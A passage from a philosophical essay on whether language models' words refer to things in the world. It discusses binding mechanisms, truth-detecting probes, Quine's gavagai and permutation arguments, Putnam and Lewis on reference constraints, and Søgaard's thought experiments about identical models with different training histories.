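vector at "Luke" = l + b₂, vector at "Lyon" = y + b₂′

where the matching numbers show what belongs together. If researchers swap the labels, the model's answers swap too.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that a simple system of this kind is not enough in longer texts. They studied nine models on ten tasks, using sentences like "Ann loves pie", and swapped activation vectors between prompts to see how a model retrieves "Ann" when asked who loves pie. When the list has only a few pairs, the model can rely on Ann's position in it. As the list grows, the record of position becomes unreliable in the middle. The models then also use the word "pie" to find its partner, or a more direct pointer to "Ann". A description that combined all three methods agreed with the models' probabilities 95% of the time.

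In another 2025 study, described by Millière and Buckner, Wu and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on short computer programs and tracked how it learned binding. If a program sets *x* to 5 and *y* to *x*, the network has to work out that *y* is 5. It first relied on shallow tricks, then developed a general method of passing values from one variable to the next. Interventions on the network confirmed that it used this method. Following this change through training provides some of the historical evidence that Quigley and Maynard ask for. The study doesn't settle what happens in ordinary models. Millière and Buckner report that a language model can have a general circuit for logical arguments and still give the wrong answer when its knowledge of the subject interferes.

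Binding is the best candidate so far for what distinguishes a sentence from a list inside a model. If the state for Ana refers to her, and the state for living in Madrid stands for that property, then a label that joins them looks much like predication. That would answer part of the sceptic's question about SmartCredit, because something in the mechanism would connect the property with the person rather than just print two expressions side by side.

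However, the labels work equally well for things that don't exist. A model can record that Frodo lives in the Shire, and even that *x* is 5, where *x* is only a letter. Binding therefore can't give the bound states their referents. It also doesn't show that the model takes the sentence to be true, because the model has to join the same two things when it reads "Suppose Ana lives in Madrid". In Frege's terms, binding is part of putting a thought together rather than judging that it is true.

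### Directions that separate true from false

Researchers look for a state connected with truth by training a probe on true sentences such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and false ones such as "Lyon is the capital of Spain". Such probes can do very well on new sentences of the same form. But when Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes in 2024 on negations of the training sentences, such as "Madrid is not the capital of Spain", the probes did worse than chance. A probe that had found truth should have reversed its answer when a sentence was negated. These probes may instead have learned something like whether a sentence resembles a simple, positive statement from Wikipedia.

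Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest four conditions that an inner state should meet before we compare it to a belief. It should track the truth, and it should be coherent, so that a sentence and its negation don't both count as true. Researchers should be able to read it the same way across different subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. The failure with negation violates the second condition and casts doubt on the third.

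Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, intervened on models to test whether they use the truth direction. They gave models a premise followed by a sentence that the premise supports or contradicts. Moving the premise's vector along the truth direction also changed the second sentence's position on it, so the models seem to use the direction when they draw on earlier text. But the probes' readings often changed when the researchers added text irrelevant to whether the sentence was true, and the kind of error depended on the model, the layer and the data.

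We can't avoid these difficulties by reading a model's confidence from its probabilities. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "The capital of Spain is Madrid" mean the same thing, but a model can assign the two strings quite different probabilities. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue that no method reliably converts the probability of tokens into a degree of belief in the claim they express.

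If researchers found a direction that worked with negations and on every subject, and training had given it the function of tracking truth, the model would have an inner counterpart of Frege's two truth values. That would be evidence against the claim in *Language Without Propositions* that models don't represent anything as true or false. But like Frege's True, the direction wouldn't show what a sentence is about, so we would still need the states for Madrid and for being the capital.

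The direction might also track what people generally say, which agrees with the truth about Madrid. Common mistakes are a better test. Many people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a direction for truth should group that sentence with the false ones, while a direction for popular opinion might not. If a model answers "Sydney", researchers could use the test for error that Millière and Buckner describe to check whether its inner state favours Sydney or Canberra. If it favours Sydney, the model may have misrepresented the facts. If it favours Canberra, something later in the processing produced the wrong name.

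## What behaviour, history and inspection can each settle

Researchers can check whether a model that answers "Sydney" has an inner state that favours Canberra, but only if they can read its activation vectors. Most chatbot users see only text. Whether we can tell "from outside" what a model's words refer to therefore depends on what "outside" means. It may mean that we have only the model's *behaviour*, the text it produces in reply to other text. It may mean that we can look at the model's *history*, which includes the texts it learned from, the people who wrote them and the city they were writing about. Or it may mean that we lack what the model's makers know about its workings, in which case it depends on how much they share. Anyone can download an open model such as Olmo 3 and inspect its vectors, but few people outside Anthropic could do the same with Claude. Even a model's makers can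 know every weight in it without knowing who wrote a particular sentence about Madrid.

### Gavagai

In 1960 W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who has to learn an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker of the language says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", and tests her guess by saying "Gavagai?" in many situations and noting when the speaker agrees. Suppose he agrees exactly when a rabbit is in view. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so is an undetached part of it and a *stage* of it, a short stretch of its life. The word could therefore stand for rabbits, rabbit parts or rabbit stages. Pointing doesn't help, because nobody can point at a rabbit without also pointing at a part and a stage of one.

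The linguist might point to a rabbit's ears and then to its tail, and ask the speaker whether this is the same gavagai as that. A yes suggests that "gavagai" stands for the whole animal only if she knows which of his expressions means "is the same as". If the one she uses means "belongs to the same rabbit as", he will say yes even if "gavagai" stands for rabbit parts. She can offset a change in how she translates one expression by changing how she translates another.

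In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) raise Quine's problem for ChatGPT's English. They argue that ChatGPT's using language well doesn't show that its words mean what ours do, and that we should look for a shared structure of concepts instead.

Someone testing a text-only model has one disadvantage compared with the linguist, because she and the model can't look at a rabbit together. But she can ask it the same question in a thousand wordings, starting a new conversation each time, which no human speaker would tolerate. Even so, a simple mathematical result shows that the truth of the model's answers can't settle what its words refer to, however many questions she asks.

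### Shifting three cities

Take a small language for talking about three cities. It has three names, three predicates, and words such as "not", "and" and "every". Let s be the function that takes Madrid to Paris, Paris to Lisbon and Lisbon to Madrid. We can give the language a second reading by applying s to the referent of every name and to everything that the predicates are true of:

| Expression | Ordinary reading | Shifted reading |
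|---|---|---|
| "Madrid" | Madrid | Paris |
| "Paris" | Paris | Lisbon |
| "Lisbon" | Lisbon | Madrid |
| "is the capital of Spain" | true of Madrid | true of Paris |
| "is a seaport" | true of Lisbon | true of Madrid |
| "is west of" | Lisbon and Madrid, Lisbon and Paris, Madrid and Paris | Madrid and Paris, Madrid and Lisbon, Paris and Lisbon |

"Madrid is the capital of Spain" is still true on the shifted reading, because "Madrid" refers to Paris and "is the capital of Spain" is true of Paris. "Lisbon is west of Madrid" is still true, and "Paris is a seaport" is still false.

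To prove that this always works, suppose that a name ordinarily refers to a, and that E is the set of cities that a predicate is ordinarily true of. On the shifted reading, the name refers to s(a), and the predicate is true of s[E], the set of all s(x) where x is in E. We have to show that

s(a) ∈ s[E] if and only if a ∈ E

If a is in E, then s(a) is in s[E] by definition. Conversely, if s(a) is in s[E], then s(a) = s(x) for some x in E. Since s never takes two different cities to the same city, a = x, so a is in E. The same reasoning works for pairs of cities, and so for "is west of".

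Simple sentences therefore keep their truth values. Adding "not" or "and" can't change this, because the truth value of the result depends only on the truth values of the parts. Every city is s(x) for exactly one city x, so a predicate is true of every city on one reading if and only if it is true of every city on the other. The same goes for "some". Longer sentences are built up through these same steps, so they keep their truth values too.

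There are 3! = 6 ways to arrange three cities, which gives six readings, including the ordinary one. For 200 cities there are 200! readings, a number with 375 digits. A model that answered every question about the cities correctly would fit all of these readings equally well. So even if we agree with a model about every truth, that doesn't settle what its names and predicates refer to.

It made sense earlier to read "Madrid" and "Spain" as "Paris" and "France", but only because Paris happens to be a capital as well. The shift doesn't depend on any such coincidence. It can also preserve truth conditions as well as truth values. We only have to say that, in any possible world, the shifted predicate is true of Paris if and only if Madrid is the capital of Spain in that world. (Worlds where one of the cities doesn't exist need extra care, because they have one city too few for the shift.)

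Quine called functions like s *proxy functions*. Reynolds's *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference* quotes a definition of a proxy function as any explicit one-to-one transformation of the objects we take there to be. Sud's *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* finds the permutation argument, often credited to Hilary Putnam, fully developed in John Wallace's work of the mid-1970s. Frege had already used a permutation in 1893, when he noticed that one of his axioms left the referents of certain terms open.

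Sud also separates this argument from the one about plus and quus. A complete list of true sentences would rule out quus, which differs from addition on sums nobody has done, but it would not rule out the shifted reading, which makes exactly the same sentences true.

The result doesn't by itself imply that there is no fact about which city "Madrid" names. Quine and Donald Davidson did draw this conclusion, but Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, points out that they also assumed that only the use of language, understood as behaviour, determines reference. We can reject this assumption and still agree with Rhee that we judge what other people refer to from their public use of words, since we can't look into their minds. Their use of words can be evidence of what they refer to without being all that determines it, just as a patient's temperature can be evidence of an infection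 without being the infection.

### Is a constraint on reference just more theory?

The obvious reply to the permutation argument is that truth alone is not enough to connect words with things. People began to use the name "Madrid" because of their dealings with Madrid, not Paris, so causal history rules out the shifted reading. The shifted predicates also tend not to stand for natural properties. With only three cities, they may look natural by luck, as when the shifted "is west of" applies to the same pairs of cities as "has more inhabitants than" (counting only people within the city limits). But in a language that covers every city, the shifted predicate would not match any relation we have a word for.

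Putnam answered that such constraints are just more theory. Suppose we add the rule that a name refers to something only if that thing caused people to use the name. "Refers to" and "caused" are two more predicates, and we can shift them along with the others. On the shifted reading, "caused" relates Paris to people's use of "Madrid", so the rule is still true. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* explains that causality, which was supposed to tie language to the world, becomes one more relation that needs an interpretation.

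Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that Putnam had misunderstood what a constraint is. The right interpretation has to *conform* to the constraint, not merely make a sentence about the constraint true. Similarly, a bridge that has to carry ten tonnes must actually carry them, and reinterpreting the sign beside it so that the sign is true doesn't meet the requirement. Putnam's defenders answer that he was asking for a plausible account of what causation is, one that explains how it can single out one referent. That is a fair request, but failure to meet it wouldn't show that causes make no difference to reference.

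Lewis thought Putnam's answer was tempting for two reasons. First, the rules of debate favour a sceptic, who can always ask what the words in the latest reply refer to. Second, we may think our words refer as they do because we intend them to. Any constraint on reference would then be one of our own thoughts, which we could reinterpret like the rest. Lewis rejected this picture, writing that "[r]eferring isn't just something we do."

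If Lewis is right, intentions can't fully explain reference for people either. In the example of the cricket bat in the window, Sita's intention to talk about an animal could select one meaning of "bat" only if her concept already stood for animals and not for something shifted. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this and still say that a word needs an intention to connect it with a concept. But something other than an intention must then connect the concept with animals, and perhaps that could connect the word with them directly.

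Lewis's paper also shows why a model's sentences can't get their meaning only from being true. He imagines a detective who introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. This works because the detective's other words already refer to things. If we tried to introduce all our words at once, by letting them refer to whatever would make everything we say true, almost any consistent set of sentences would be true in almost any world. A model that consistently wrote that Lisbon is the capital of Spain would be right, because we could take its "Lisbon" to name Madrid. Models clearly make mistakes, so something else must at least partly determine what their words refer to.

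Lewis preferred naturalness to causes as the extra constraint. He thought that an object made up of the coffee in his cup, some ink, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe was a very poor candidate for a referent compared with ordinary things. But he admitted that rabbit parts are hardly worse candidates than rabbits, so naturalness does little to solve Quine's original problem. Sud argues that natural properties are enough to fix the reference of predicates only if some meanings of logical words such as "some" are also more natural than others. Paris is also as natural a referent for a name as Madrid, so on Lewis's view only the strange predicates count against the shifted reading of "Madrid", which a causal chain excludes more directly.

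### Interpretation from behaviour and from everything else

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that Davidson thought a fully informed interpreter could use radical interpretation to learn everything there is to learn about what a stranger means. The interpreter has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. If a man says the same sentence whenever it rains, the sentence probably means that it is raining.

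Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares this with Lewis's 1974 version. Davidson's interpreter knows only how the stranger behaves, while Lewis's knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including the state of his brain, and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Chalmers adds a version for AI, which he calls *computational interpretation*. It starts from a model's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its surroundings.

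Suppose a company replaced its chatbot with a table that stored the same answer to every question of up to a hundred words. An interpreter who knew only the answers would have to interpret the table and the model the same way. Lewis's interpreter could say that the model had beliefs and the table didn't. But if the company had copied the answers from the model, "Madrid" in the table would presumably still refer to the city, as it does on a photocopy. Here the system's internal workings matter more to whether it has a mind than to what the name refers to.

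Behaviour may not even settle whether a model has beliefs. Some models change their answer when a user rewords the question, and Chalmers suggests that in those cases they have no stable belief about it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether a model's outputs are consistent enough to be best explained by goals. They find its behaviour in games suggestive but inconclusive.

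### What activation vectors add

Nobody has the information about Karl's brain that Lewis imagined, but researchers with full access to a model have nearly all the computational facts. Chalmers proposes that they try to build a *thought logger*, which would keep a list of what a system represents as true, its goals and how confident it is. In his example, a log for a chess program might record that its goal is to win, that it assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning if it makes a certain queen move, and that its next goal is to make that move. He allows that a system might have such goals and representations without having a mind, as a thermostat arguably does.

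A log that lists only active concepts would not be enough to tell whether a model treats the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as true, because the same concepts could be active when the model only supposes it. A user who sees the sentence might not be able to tell either.

Chalmers discusses a 2022 experiment that shows how an intervention can also correct an impression we get from behaviour. Researchers looked for the activations that led the model GPT-J to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then edited the model so that it answered "Rome". It also began to advise people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as if it now believed that the tower was there. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower", so the edit had changed something narrower than a person's belief about where the tower is.

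We count the edited model's answer as false only because we take "the Eiffel Tower" to refer to the same tower as before. The history of the name explains why it does, which the edit doesn't show. Researchers rely on similar assumptions when they label a feature. To find out that a feature stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, they look at which texts and pictures activate it, so they must already know what those texts and pictures are about. In the work on Claude 3 Sonnet that Chalmers describes, Claude did much of the labelling.

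The permutation argument also applies to inner states. If a model has a state for each of our three cities, we can reassign the cities among the states without changing anything inside the model. In 1928 the mathematician M. H. A. Newman made a related objection to Bertrand Russell, that it is trivial to find a match between two structures. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that it isn't trivial for a model, because the distances between its vectors are fixed.

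For example, Madrid is about 500 km from Lisbon and 1,050 km from Paris, and Lisbon is about 1,450 km from Paris. Suppose that the vectors for "Madrid" and "Lisbon" are 5 units apart, those for "Madrid" and "Paris" 10.5, and those for "Lisbon" and "Paris" 14.5. On the shifted reading, "Madrid" and "Lisbon" would stand for Paris and Madrid, which are 1,050 km apart, though their vectors are the closest pair. Only the ordinary reading matches all three distances.

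A determined sceptic could shift the relation "is 500 km from" as well. Lewis would answer that ordinary distance is far more natural than shifted distance, which seems a good reason to prefer the ordinary reading. Even so, if two planets had identical texts, and the cities called "Madrid", "Paris" and "Lisbon" were the same distances apart on both, the vectors would match both sets of cities. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also points out that systems trained on different languages or kinds of data share a structure that includes words for things that don't exist, such as "unicorn" and "Sherlock Holmes". The shared conceptual structure that Rane and colleagues want us to look for would be evidence that a model sorts things as we do, but it wouldn't by itself show that the model's words refer to anything.

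### Two identical models with different histories

Søgaard distinguishes *inferential* semantics, which concerns how pieces of text relate to each other, from *referential* semantics, which concerns how they relate to the world. He finds five positions on language models:

- They have only syntax, as John Searle's and Bender and Koller's arguments suggest.
- They have inferential but not referential semantics, a position he attributes to Piantadosi and Hill and to Baggio and Murphy.
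- They have both, because the structure of their vectors matches the structure of what they represent. Søgaard has defended this himself.
- They have both, because they belong to chains of communication, as Mandelkern and Linzen and Koch argue.
- They have inferential semantics, but only chatbots can have referential semantics too, because chatbots learn from people's feedback. He attributes this to Patrick Butlin and to Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2023 paper.

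The attribution to Coelho Mollo and Millière is a little too simple, since they also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining can be enough in some domains.

Søgaard uses a thought experiment to object to the view that only chatbots refer. Engineers put a base model, A, through the usual training on people's feedback, but A is already so good at conversation that the training changes none of its weights. The resulting model, B, is identical to A, but only B has been trained on feedback, so on this view only B's words refer. Suppose someone put both models online and people made copies of copies. Søgaard finds it absurd that some copies would refer and others wouldn't, when no examination of the files could show which were which.

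Externalists can answer this because they already accept something similar about people. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and reference*, argued that two people in identical psychological states can use a word for different things, as the man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth do with "water". The copies aren't a special problem either. If someone shuffles a genuine banknote together with a perfect forgery, nobody may ever know which is which, but one of them is still genuine because of where it came from.

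But the people on the two planets had contact with different liquids, whereas A and B learned from the same texts about the same city. They differ only in a stage of training that changed nothing, and it is harder to believe that such a stage could give B's words their referents. A defender can reply that natural selection often keeps a trait unchanged, and that this partly explains why the trait is still there. Similarly, if B had given bad answers, the feedback would have changed it. This may be enough to give B's inner states a function that A's don't have, but it is a much weaker reason to say that "Madrid" refers to a city in B's output and to nothing in A's. Anyone who thinks that names get their referents from the training texts can say that it refers to the city in both.

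Søgaard also uses a thought experiment to argue against relying on chains of communication. One company trains a copy of a model not to be sexist, and another trains a second copy to be socialist, but by coincidence the two end up identical. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" would surely mean the same from either model, since both learned those words before either company changed them. We might be less sure about "That is a fair wage" if the people who gave feedback at the two companies used "fair" for different things. An externalist could say that their feedback affected what the word stands for only if it changed how the model uses the word. Søgaard answers that a tiny change in one weight could then make the difference between meaning and no meaning. But "fair" could change what it stands for without becoming meaningless, because it would still have a meaning from its earlier history.

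Søgaard treats reference and understanding together, which is part of the difficulty. In another of his examples, two models learn from the same text but start with different random weights. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one connects "door" with slamming and the other connects it with Benny. Søgaard says that the first model seems to understand language better, despite the identical training text. That sounds right, and we could find out which model is which by inspecting them. Yet "door" can refer to doors in both outputs, just as it can when a child and a carpenter say it. It would be very strange if two identical models differed in what they *understood*, because understanding should affect what a system can do. But a difference in what their words refer to need not affect what they can do.

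Søgaard himself takes a sixth position, that both internal structure and outside causes can give a model's words referents. He suggests that a model's internal map of the world is better suited to colour words, and chains of communication to names, which fits the differences between "Madrid" and general words such as "tall". Chalmers reaches a similar compromise about what we can learn from inspection. If we know only a model's internal states, we can describe what it represents as "the clear liquid around here", but we need to know about the model's surroundings to say that the liquid is water.

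How much an outsider can find out depends on the word. She needs hardly any access to the model to find out what "Madrid" refers to, because it is public knowledge which city people have called by that name. If a chatbot tells a user in Lamar County, Texas, where there is a city called Paris, that Paris has about two million inhabitants, she may need both the training texts and the activation vectors to find out where the number came from.

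The table shows what would have to be settled under each theory. "Behaviour", "history" and "internal states" mean those of the model unless otherwise noted. Whether a sentence is true also depends on the world.

| Theory | Names | Predicates | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-historical chain | History | History for words like "water", disputed for words like "capital" | History, through the names and some predicates |
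| Millikan's proper functions | History | History | History |
| Speaker's intentions | Internal states, plus the community's conventions | Internal states, plus the community's conventions | Internal states, plus the community's conventions |
| Stone and Stojnić's account of words | Internal states select a word, and history gives it its meaning | The same as for names | Internal states also select the logical form |
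| Conceptual role | Internal states and behaviour, which leave the referent open | Internal states and behaviour, which work best for logical words | Internal states and behaviour, which give inferences but perhaps no truth condition |
| Davidson's interpretation | Behaviour, which leaves the referent open | Behaviour, which leaves the concept open | Behaviour |
| Lewis's interpretation | All three, plus the naturalness of the referents | All three, plus the naturalness of the properties | All three |
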